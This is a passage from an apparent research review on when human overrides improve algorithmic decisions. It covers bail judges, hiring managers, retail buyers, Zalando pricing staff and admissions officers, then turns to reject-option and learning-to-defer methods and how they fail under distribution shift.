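The consequences of erring in each direction are probably part of the explanation. If someone under light supervision commits a serious crime, people may blame the officer, but few will notice an unnecessary visit each month. Sales staff press forecasters to raise their forecasts. Call workers also have reasons for caution, but the county can investigate only a limited number of cases, and a needless investigation may displace a necessary one. This limit works rather like a cap on the number of overrides.

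The groups also differed in what they knew. Call workers had just heard an account of the family and could read the full records. Sales forecasters sometimes knew about a coming promotion or a lost customer. Their large changes tended to rest on such knowledge and did better than their small ones. Many probation officers gave reasons based on factors already included in the score. An override is unlikely to improve a well-tested rule if it rests only on information the rule already uses.

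It probably also matters whether people can see that the rule is wrong in the case before them. A call worker might see that a family's score made no sense given several earlier reports in its file. An officer has no comparable evidence that a low score is wrong for a particular man, and if he stays out of trouble under close supervision, she may conclude that she was right to be strict. Forecasters find out their errors within weeks, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin visited kept effective records of why staff had changed forecasts. A forecaster could therefore see that she had been wrong without learning which of her reasons to distrust.

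These explanations are plausible, but the three settings differ in too many ways to separate them. The contrast may also come partly from how researchers judged the overrides. Probation officers had to predict rearrests better than a working tool, while the call workers had to do better than a tool with a known fault. The officers fill in the 15 items themselves, so they might have caught errors just as well if their software had started adding up the points wrongly.

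## Quasi-experiments in hiring and bail

Probation officers, sales forecasters and hotline workers do such different jobs that it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results comes from skill. Bail judges in a single court are easier to compare. They see the same risk score and take whatever cases come up on their shifts, so if one judge's overrides have better results than another's, the mix of cases is probably not the reason. Researchers call this a quasi-experiment because ordinary scheduling gives the judges roughly similar cases, as random assignment would in an experiment.

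### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points score based on facts such as age, prior arrests and current charges predicted misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. It recommended release for about 84 per cent of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

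The table shows what this means for 1,000 defendants, in rounded numbers.

| Score recommends | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 740, conduct seen | 100, conduct never seen |
| Detention | 85, conduct seen | 75, conduct never seen |

To count the mistakes among the 100 harsh overrides, we would need to know how many of those defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released. We can't observe that because they were in jail, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

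Misconduct can be measured for the 85 lenient overrides because judges released these defendants. They were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than the defendants whom judges released in line with the score. This doesn't show that the judges chose badly, because all 160 defendants in the bottom row had high risk scores, and even the safest of them might do worse than people with low scores. The fairer comparison is with the 75 who stayed in jail, but what they would have done if released is also unknown.

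We cannot determine how many judges did worse than the score by assuming the best or worst about detained defendants, because the share ranges from none to 98 per cent depending on the assumption.

### Strict and lenient judges

Near-random assignment helps because strict and lenient judges then receive similar defendants. Suppose two judges each get 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 commit misconduct, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom nine do. To see whether a risk score could do better than the strict judge, we can start with the lenient judge's 90 releases and detain the 20 people with the highest scores. If eight of the 14 are among those 20, only six of the remaining 70 commit misconduct, compared with the strict judge's nine. Both methods release 70 people, and the calculation uses only recorded outcomes. However, the lenient judge had already detained ten people,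 so the result doesn't depend on the score alone.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used near-random assignment to compare bail judges with an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the algorithm as building many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. In an earlier draft of their bail study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) credit Kleinberg's team with showing that such algorithms can substantially outperform judges who work without one.

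That still compares an expert with a formula. Researchers need to study judges who have seen the score and can depart from it to learn whether overrides help.

### Judges and the score at the same release rate

A judge may override a score because she wants to release fewer people in general, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the disagreement tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore calculated, for each judge,

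difference = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate,

where both rates cover only released defendants, and the score releases the same share of defendants as the judge. If she is stricter than the score's designers but ranks people just as the score does, the difference is zero. If she ranks them better, it is negative.

1. To find the score's misconduct rate, the researchers took all the defendants at or below a given score, including those whom judges had detained. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
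2. They drew a straight line through the judges' points and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes would be missing. For example, if judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct of 12 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent, the line reaches 14 per cent. Near-random assignment justifies this step, because each judge's defendants should be about equally risky on average.
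3. They repeated this at other cut-offs, to cover release rates from just under 70 per cent to 100 per cent, and matched each judge with the score at her own release rate.
4. They corrected the results for chance, since a judge with few cases can look brilliant or terrible through luck.

If the court had released everyone the score recommended releasing, about 84.5 per cent of defendants, an estimated 13.8 per cent of those released would have committed misconduct. A judge with the same release rate and a misconduct rate of 16.2 per cent therefore does 2.4 percentage points worse than the score.

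At the judges' existing release rates, discretion also raised misconduct on average, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The remaining 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the score.

These figures are the same in the 2022 draft and the 2023 working paper. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the abstract, they again report the 90 and 10 per cent figures and conclude that "most" judges' overrides were no better than random.

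The estimate that 90 per cent of judges do not beat the score has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the share who do could plausibly be anything from none to just over a fifth. The correction for chance also assumes that judges' true differences follow a bell curve, which always implies that some judges beat the score. But a method without this assumption gives a similar share, 8 per cent.

### Worse than chance

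Judges released about 83 per cent of defendants before trial, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that this rate would have fallen to 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. The number of defendants committing misconduct would still have risen, from about 132 to 147 per 1,000, because more of them would have been free.

Those figures suggest, strangely, that judges detained people who were much safer than the ones they released, but they are too uncertain to rule out the opposite. The 170 people in jail would have accounted for only 15 of the 147, a misconduct rate of about 9 per cent. The 14.7 per cent is uncertain by a couple of points either way, though, so the 9 per cent could be anywhere from about zero to 20.

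Money bail could also explain much of the puzzle. Judges in this city often require a payment for release, so some people stay in jail because they can't afford it. In the 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues tested other definitions of release and other ways of filling in the missing outcomes.

| Version of the test | Judges worse than the score | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
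| Other ways of estimating missing outcomes | 87% to 98% | 41% to 92% |
| Counting only release within three days | 85% | 48% |
| Counting only release without money bail | Nearly all | 8% |

Most judges did worse than the score in every row, but the evidence that most would have done better by tossing a coin is much weaker. Judges who set bail may have misjudged what defendants could afford as well as how they would behave, but the records don't show whether a judge who set a high amount meant to keep the defendant in jail.

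### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the score, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group is therefore larger than the tenth of judges who beat the score, and probably includes some who did not. Its average misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the score's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. If both averages are weighted by cases, the high-skill group decided about 22 per cent of the cases.

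The two groups overrode the score about equally often and at similar points on its scale, so a court could not have identified its better judges by counting overrides. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the score used. For instance, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not.

The researchers then built a model for each group that predicted its release decisions from the facts used in the score. If the judges had followed these models, both groups would have done slightly worse than the score, by nearly the same amount. In practice, the better judges did better than their model, and the others did worse than theirs. The difference seems to have come from private information.

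Much of that information was on paper. Judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained details that the score ignored, such as the exact charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and any warnings from court staff. Low-skill judges were harder on people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

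These habits explain only part of the low-skill group's extra 3.5 points. A model based on both the report and the facts behind the score could account for about 1.0 point. Most of the rest probably came from judges treating similar files differently.

Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to news about other defendants. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone who had been released before trial and was now charged with murder or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released him, and his arrest was almost no evidence about the next defendant. Even so, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while those of the better judges hardly changed. Release rates overall were back to normal by the fourth shift. The pattern makes sense, but the evidence that the two groups differ is borderline. Each estimate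 has a standard error of 2.2 points, so if the estimates are independent, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the others reported giving more weight to demographics, especially race.

The two groups of judges also set different conditions of release. The better judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision, 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, and 9.9 points less likely to set money bail. The method assumes that defendants would behave the same whichever judge released them. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from the conditions they set. Other judges would then have a good reason to set the same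 conditions, but the advantage would be weaker evidence that the better judges knew when the score was wrong.

### Racial disparities

Although the score in this city did not use race, Angelova and colleagues found in the 2022 draft that following it would release white defendants substantially more often than non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. People often defend discretion by arguing that a judge can correct an unfair score, and about a third of the judges did have smaller disparities than the score. The low-skill judges, as a group, made the disparity larger.

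Judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to produce a smaller racial disparity than it did, though they did not eliminate the disparity. So the low-skill judges had not, in general, given up accuracy for racial fairness.

The reaction to other people's crimes also differed by race. After such a case, release rates fell by 10.0 percentage points for non-white defendants and by 0.7 points for white defendants. The drop for white defendants could easily be due to chance.

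However, a measure based partly on arrests can miss some unfairness. If the police are quicker to arrest non-white people for the same behaviour, those people will appear to have a higher potential for misconduct. A judge who detains more of them for that reason could look even-handed.

### Exceptions in hiring

Employers face the same gap in their records, because they never find out how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An outside company supplied an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning, and its algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

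The test seems to have been useful. The firms introduced it in different places at different times, and people hired with it stayed substantially longer than people hired without it. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These gaps matter in a job where the median departing worker lasted 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training. They may also understate how well the test predicts, because managers who hired a red applicant presumably saw something else they liked.

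Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. Suppose ten applicants are rated green and five are rated yellow, the lower rating. If the manager hires four greens and two yellows, both yellow hires are exceptions because six greens were still available.

Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, compared with managers who had similar pools of applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test lacked, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more. Some exceptions may still have been very good, since the study compares managers' average hires.

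The hiring result also differs from the bail result, where judges' override rates did not predict their skill. Perhaps the hiring managers who trusted their impressions more had less accurate ones.

But Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that their count of exceptions may be wrong, because they could see who applied and who started work, but not who received an offer. If the six greens in the example had all turned the job down, the manager would be counted as making two exceptions despite having followed the test. When other jobs are plentiful, greens may refuse more offers and new workers may leave sooner, so counted exceptions and short stays could rise together even if every manager followed the test. The researchers ran further analyses to limit this problem, but they would need records of the offers to remove it.

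### Other goals and imperfect outcomes

A judge may also do badly on this kind of test because she is pursuing a different goal. That explanation is weaker in this city, where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. It does not let them detain someone for refusing to admit guilt, for example. A judge who is cautious in general would not do worse on the test for that reason, because the comparison holds her release rate fixed.

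A judge might still care far more about some kinds of misconduct than others. Angelova and colleagues analysed missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the score. But they used the lowest available cost within each type, so a murder counted no more than an assault, and a judge who was unusually good at preventing murders would get little credit. Such a judge would be hard to identify anyway, because violent arrests occurred in only about 2 per cent of cases.

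Judges may also want to avoid blame. Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because she can point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends. She can't do this if she releases someone against a recommendation, so she may detain a person she believes is safe, and her decision will then look like a poor prediction.

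Extrapolating missing outcomes is a smaller worry for the main result. At lower scores, there was usually at least one judge who released every defendant, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate far. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the score.

The outcomes are only proxies. Rearrests depend on the police, and an employee who stays for a year may just have had no better offer. Managers might reasonably accept shorter stays in exchange for better work. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions led to higher output. That makes this explanation less plausible for the firms with output records, although output per hour can also miss careless work.

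### Finding the skilled judges in advance

If a tenth of judges really can improve on the score, a court would want to know which ones. Experience, sex, race, politics and legal training didn't predict which judges had this skill. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With eight traits and habits tested, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant through luck. But the 2022 draft found the same pattern in the size of judges' differences from the score, and luck is a less likely explanation for that result. A law enforcement background is still a crude guide, and a court that relied on it would wrongly exclude some good judges.

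A judge's own record is a more promising predictor of her performance. Angelova and colleagues split the records of the 54 judges with enough cases into an earlier and a later half. If the first half predicted that a judge would do one point worse than the score, she did 0.69 points worse on average in the second. Skill therefore seems to persist, but the standard error is 0.27, so how much it persists is quite uncertain.

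This is much better evidence about groups of judges than about any one of them. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released roughly 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate near 15 per cent, chance gives her rate a standard error of 1.6 points, which is larger than the better group's advantage over the score. A court would need about 2,600 cases from a judge with a 1.5-point advantage to show, at the usual level of confidence, that she was not just lucky. At the average pace in this city, that would take about 15 years, and the court would have to assume that the score, the police and the judge stayed much the same throughout.

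## Field experiments that allowed or blocked overrides

A retailer can learn about overrides much faster than a court, because it can allow them in some shops, block them in others and compare the profits. Suppose buyers at a chain veto 1,000 of a rule's decisions to drop a product. The chain honours 500 of the vetoes, chosen at random, and drops the other 500 products anyway. If the products it kept earn an average of $40 each over the next year, and the shelf space freed by each dropped product earns an average of $45, the vetoes cost the chain an average of $5 each.

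A chain that honours every veto never observes the $45, just as a court never observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Random assignment supplies the missing figure, regardless of why the buyers chose those 1,000 products. But it does not show which vetoes were good, because an average loss of $5 could come from 1,000 slightly bad vetoes or from 400 excellent ones and 600 terrible ones.

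### Vetoes at a car-parts chain

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at an American car parts retailer. As George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains, drivers rarely wait for a part to arrive, so a shop without it loses the sale. But there are so many different parts that the retailer's stock turns over only about once a year. The retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part at each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged poor sellers for removal. The retailer's buyers vetoed more than half of these removals. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer honoured the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

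Honouring the vetoes reduced overall profitability by 5.77 per cent. It raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage parts, meaning those new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which were the majority. If growth-stage parts supplied 5 per cent of profit, for example, the vetoes must have cut profit on the other parts by about 7.3 per cent.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers had private information about new parts. A new part has no sales history for a tool to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see the early demand before shops do. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discuss this demand constantly. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary what the buyers knew.

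### Changing the forecast instead

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast for a product, which an algorithm then used to set stock levels. The researchers report that this raised profit by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software.

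The merchants seem to have known something about individual products. Let ε be the software's forecasting error and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Changing the software's forecasts adds the variance of the changes, var(η), to the variance of the error, so the changes reduce the error variance only if their covariance with the software's error is below −var(η)/2. According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the error of −2,065. They therefore added 2,361 to the error variance and removed 4,130, twice the size of the covariance. The merchants moved the average forecast by only 0.32, and correcting a constant bias would not have reduced the variance.

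The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Nearly all the extra profit came from the products that had earned the most in the previous year.

| Products, ranked by gross margin | Share of gross margin | Share of the gain from merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 62% | 66% |
| Second tenth | 21% | 31% |
| Third tenth | 8% | 10% |
| The other seven tenths | 9% | −7% |

This is partly because products with higher margins earn more per sale. But the merchants also seem to have judged those products better. Their changes cut the average squared error per store from 2.55 to 1.81 in the half of products with higher margins and raised it from 2.18 to 2.69 in the other half, though that rise may be due to chance. Perhaps they thought harder when more money was at stake.

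The merchants raised profit on established products with high margins, but they hardly changed the average squared error for established products, which was 2.26 without them and 2.25 with them. Better forecasts for valuable products offset worse ones for cheap products. A company that judged its merchants only by average accuracy could therefore miss the gain in profit.

### Vetoes against forecasts

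The two spare-parts experiments gave opposite overall results, and the mix of new and old products does not explain why. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the forecast experiment were at the growth stage. Merchants again did especially well with those products, but established products accounted for about 70 per cent of the total gain, by a rough calculation from the published averages. In the veto experiment, buyers had lowered profit on established products.

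The products may have differed in other ways. Buyers with a veto judged only parts that the tool had already flagged as poor sellers. In the forecast experiment, the products under review could gain or lose stores, although removals outnumbered additions four to one.

Another possible explanation is the point at which people intervened. Suppose it costs $10 a year to keep a part on the shelf, and the tool forecasts that the part will earn $7. A buyer has heard something encouraging and expects $9. If she can only veto the removal, she may do so because she thinks the forecast is too low, and the shop loses $1. If she can raise the forecast to $9, the tool uses her information and still removes the part. If she had heard something that justified a forecast of $15, the shop would have kept the part either way.

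A veto also works in only one direction. A buyer can keep a part that the tool would drop, but can't drop one that it would keep, so any fondness for familiar products leads to too much stock. Merchants who change forecasts, however, can raise or lower them.

This explanation is conjecture, but it fits other research. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* argues that people's forecasts can improve an algorithm's predictions even when they are less accurate than the algorithm's own. It recommends asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for facts the algorithm lacks, instead of asking for a complete forecast. In an online experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, which raised their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. Steering them to depart from the algorithm only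 on the basis of their private information cut errors by 34 per cent. So it matters how an organisation asks for people's knowledge, though neither paper's result comes from comparing a veto with a changed forecast.

The setting may also have changed between the two experiments. Both took place at car parts retailers, possibly the same chain, since George Mason University mentioned in 2021 that the researchers were working on further experiments with the first retailer. Even at one chain, the software could have got worse or the merchants better in the meantime. Each experiment randomly assigned whether people's changes took effect, but nobody has randomly assigned vetoes to some products and forecast changes to others, so comparing the two experiments gives no stronger evidence than comparing two sets of ordinary records.

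### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country. It uses forecasts of how many units will sell at each of 15 discount levels. Category managers, who each specialise in one kind of clothing, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Zalando blocked these overrides. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the company.

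They ranked proposed overrides with a filter that subtracts the profit predicted at the algorithm's price from the profit predicted at the manager's price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coat costs Zalando €30. The algorithm would charge €50, with a forecast of ten sales and a profit of €200. A manager proposes €40, with a forecast of 18 sales and a profit of €180, so the override scores −€20. If the forecast at €40 were 25 sales, the profit would be €250 and the score would be +€50.

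An algorithm with that forecast would not choose €40 itself because Zalando limits how far it can change a price in a week, among other safeguards. Managers can go beyond those limits, and Huelden and colleagues believe the best overrides are those where managers do this and the forecasts also favour the change.

To limit the risk to the business, the researchers began by blocking only the lower-scoring half of the overrides. This experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days and blocked all overrides in the treatment group. In both, they randomised whole groups of similar products, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a similar pair instead. The table gives the effects of blocking on products for which managers had proposed discounts (in the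 larger experiment, discounts that Zalando had also approved).

| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment, lower-scoring half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment, all | +14% | −38% | −13%, not significant |
| Larger experiment, lower-scoring half | +14% | −21% | +10.5%, not significant |
| Larger experiment, higher-scoring half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

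Across the whole range in the larger experiment, including the many products without overrides, neither revenue nor profit changed significantly. For the overridden products, the 13 per cent fall in profit was also not significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 29 per cent to a rise of 4 per cent, so the managers were more likely helping than harming.

The larger experiment is good evidence that the filter could pick out useful overrides, since blocking the higher-scoring half cut profit by about a third. The evidence that it could pick out harmful ones is less consistent. The 237 per cent gain is so large partly because the products' total profit or loss was small before the gain. With the overrides in place, one half of that sample would have lost money on average. But revenue also fell much less for low-scoring overrides in the larger experiment, so the two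 sets of overrides probably differed in other ways too.

The profit figures may also understate the value of the managers' discounts. Managers often proposed them because they expected to be left with too much stock. When Zalando blocked the discounts in the smaller experiment, unit sales fell by 65 per cent, and the company still had the unsold clothes. If it had to sell them for very little at the end of the season, the discounts would have been worth more than they seemed after 15 days.

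Some of the harm may have come from applying a single discount to all countries. Category managers always did this, partly because pricing each country separately would have been too much work. Blocking the overrides let prices vary more between countries. A manager could be right that a coat was overpriced in Poland and still lose money by cutting its price in Switzerland. Overrides for single countries might have done better, but neither experiment tested them.

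### When the filter shares the rule's mistake

The filter relies on Zalando's own forecasts, so it may miss the same things as the algorithm. Suppose a style of boot that costs €30 has just gone out of fashion. The forecast is still 10 sales at €50, for a profit of €200, and 20 sales at €35, for a profit of €100. A manager who has noticed the change proposes €35. Her override scores −€100, and the filter blocks it. In fact, one person would buy the boots at €50 and 12 would at €35, so her price would have earned €60 instead of €20.

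The manager's private information is most useful in cases like this. A filter that prevents false exceptions can also block correct overrides like hers. The loss would be greatest after a sudden change in fashion, when the forecasts are wrong for many products at once. The Zalando results show that the filter worked fairly well on average over two weeks, but they can't show how it would work after such a change.

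### Store managers who raised prices

Zalando's managers could only lower prices, but *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set their own. In principle, this let them use what they knew about local customers. They made little use of it for the first two months. Then they tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs, and sales and revenue fell significantly. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

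In follow-up laboratory experiments, participants also tended to raise prices, and they raised them more when they had to click to see how price affected demand. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback seemed to reduce this bias. Better training and a better display might therefore have prevented some of the losses without removing the power to override.

But profit can rise even when revenue falls. If a drug costs the chain $60 and ten people buy it at $100, revenue is $1,000 and profit is $400. If the manager charges $110 and loses one customer, revenue falls to $990 while profit rises to $450. A price rise is most likely to increase profit at stores with little competition. The losses in sales and revenue therefore do not show whether the managers' decisions were bad for the chain, though they may well have been bad for patients.

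### Admissions scores that differ by chance

Blocking overrides at random is harder to justify when the decisions are about people. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in college admissions that let officers keep their discretion. They asked whether the officers' judgement stops arbitrary differences between scores from affecting decisions.

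A selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The officers used it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone. Lee and colleagues built two such models in the same way, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers. This was ethically acceptable because neither model was clearly better, so the officers were not shown a score known to be too low.

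Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference on average, but that may be too strong. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to 1.1 points, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. However, the effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it probably would have if officers had relied heavily on them.

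Lee and colleagues point out that the result does not show that the officers were good at overseeing the model. Officers who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result. The experiment also had no correct score to judge the officers against, so it could not measure whether they, like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, noticed errors. Bail judges in Albright's study responded much more strongly to an algorithm, perhaps because it gave them a recommendation as well as a score.

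### Short trials in stable conditions

Businesses can run these experiments partly because profit is easy to measure. A shop knows within weeks what a product earned, and a mistaken override costs it a few dollars. A parole board may wait years for an outcome, and has to weigh the harm of a new crime against a year of someone's freedom. Even for a business, profit during the trial can leave out later losses, such as sales to customers who don't come back after finding an empty shelf.

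Short trials can also miss how people respond to a new arrangement. The pharmacy chain would have learned very little from a two-month trial. At Zalando, the category managers in the smaller experiment did not know that the company was blocking their overrides, so they carried on as usual. The Lucas critique applies here too, because managers would find out if the company blocked low-scoring overrides permanently, and they might then stop looking for exceptions or propose only discounts that they expected the filter to accept.

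None of these experiments was designed to test overrides before and after a large, sudden change in conditions. The best evidence on unfamiliar cases comes from the growth-stage car parts, for which the software had little or no history. Merchants raised profit on these parts in both experiments. But new parts arrive regularly and are easy to identify. A sudden change can leave the software with as little useful history for an old part as for a new one, and a chain that allows overrides only for new products would keep its buyers from correcting the old part's forecast.

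## Designing and testing hybrid systems

A chain that allows overrides only for new products has fixed in advance which decisions people may change. Designers of other hybrid systems have to set a similar limit, but many would rather decide case by case, leaving people the decisions they make better than the rule does.

### Which cases go to a person

One long-established method is to let a rule decline to decide when it is unsure. Engineers call this the reject option. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, had the idea by 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), and he analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a mistake costs 1 and handing a case to a person costs c. If the rule's likeliest answer has a probability p of being right, deciding costs 1 − p on average, so the rule should hand the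 case over when

1 − p > c.

With c = 0.2, the rule decides only if its answer is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. The probability estimates can be fairly rough because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision.

The cost c covers the person's time and mistakes, and it is the same for every case, as if people were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer program that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these to a doctor even if the doctor was worse at them than the program. The paper proposes "learning to defer", in which the program also takes account of how well the person does on each kind of case. The figures below are invented.

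| Kind of mark | Patients | Program right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 800 | 95% | 90% |
| Mark without pigment | 100 | 65% | 55% |
| Mark on scarred skin | 100 | 88% | 95% |

The doctor would be wrong about 13 per cent of all 1,000 patients, so let c = 0.13. Under Chow's rule, the program hands over only the marks without pigment to the doctor, and 903 patients get the right diagnosis, fewer than the 913 the program would get right alone. If it hands over the marks on scarred skin instead, 920 do.

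Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the program. Their method learns this policy from past cases by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer and rewarding it whenever the expert was right. If the program's best answer is right with probability p and the expert is right with probability d, the program's scores settle at p/(1 + d) for that answer and d/(1 + d) for handing over. For a mark on scarred skin, these scores are 0.88/1.95 = 0.45 and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the doctor gets the case. For a mark without pigment, they are 0.42 and 0.35, so the program keeps it.

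Training both parts together also lets a simple program specialise in cases the expert finds hard. However, a program that has learned to leave scarred skin to the doctor may assess it poorly on a busy night when no doctor is free.

Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer made decisions more accurate or fairer even when the person was biased or inconsistent, because the program could decide the cases that person handled badly. However, their experiments used simulated people. A real clinic would need many cases with both the doctor's answer and the correct one, and selective labels often make those hard to get.

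### When the program is confidently wrong

Chow's rule and learning to defer both depend on estimated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and distribution shift can make the errors very large. Suppose a clinic that uses a program to classify moles buys a new camera. When the program reported 95 per cent confidence on the old camera's photographs, it was right 95 per cent of the time. On the new photographs it is right 60 per cent of the time but still reports 95 per cent confidence, so it decides all these cases itself instead of passing them to the doctor. Learning to defer does not help, because the program learned from the old photographs that the doctor was worse than the program at classifying ordinary moles.

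*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for handing a case to a person. The case may be ambiguous, because the recorded facts fit more than one answer, or novel, because nothing in the training data resembled it. Low model confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but may not reveal novelty.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite pictures. On clean pictures, a model's confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. As faults such as cloud and motion blur got worse, setting aside the least confident 10 per cent of cases stopped improving accuracy on the rest. For the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy, because they were right more often on the cases set aside than on the ones kept. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) likewise found that leading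 methods did not reject cases consistently under distribution shift.

Learned handovers may be even more fragile. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, used about 101,000 photographs of the eye, about 3 per cent of which showed glaucoma. One program that had learned when to hand over cases mostly handed over the glaucoma images, whether or not it could classify them. When the researchers added visual noise, it consistently handed over images it would have classified correctly. The most robust method measured how much slightly different versions of one network disagreed. None of the programs could classify photographs from an unfamiliar camera acceptably, so there was no point in testing their handovers on those.

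The study covers only two learned methods and one main dataset. Both methods assign a fixed penalty to handing over a case, as Chow did, and neither learned from a particular doctor's record. The study is therefore better evidence against training a program to recognise its own mistakes than against taking account of the doctor's skill.

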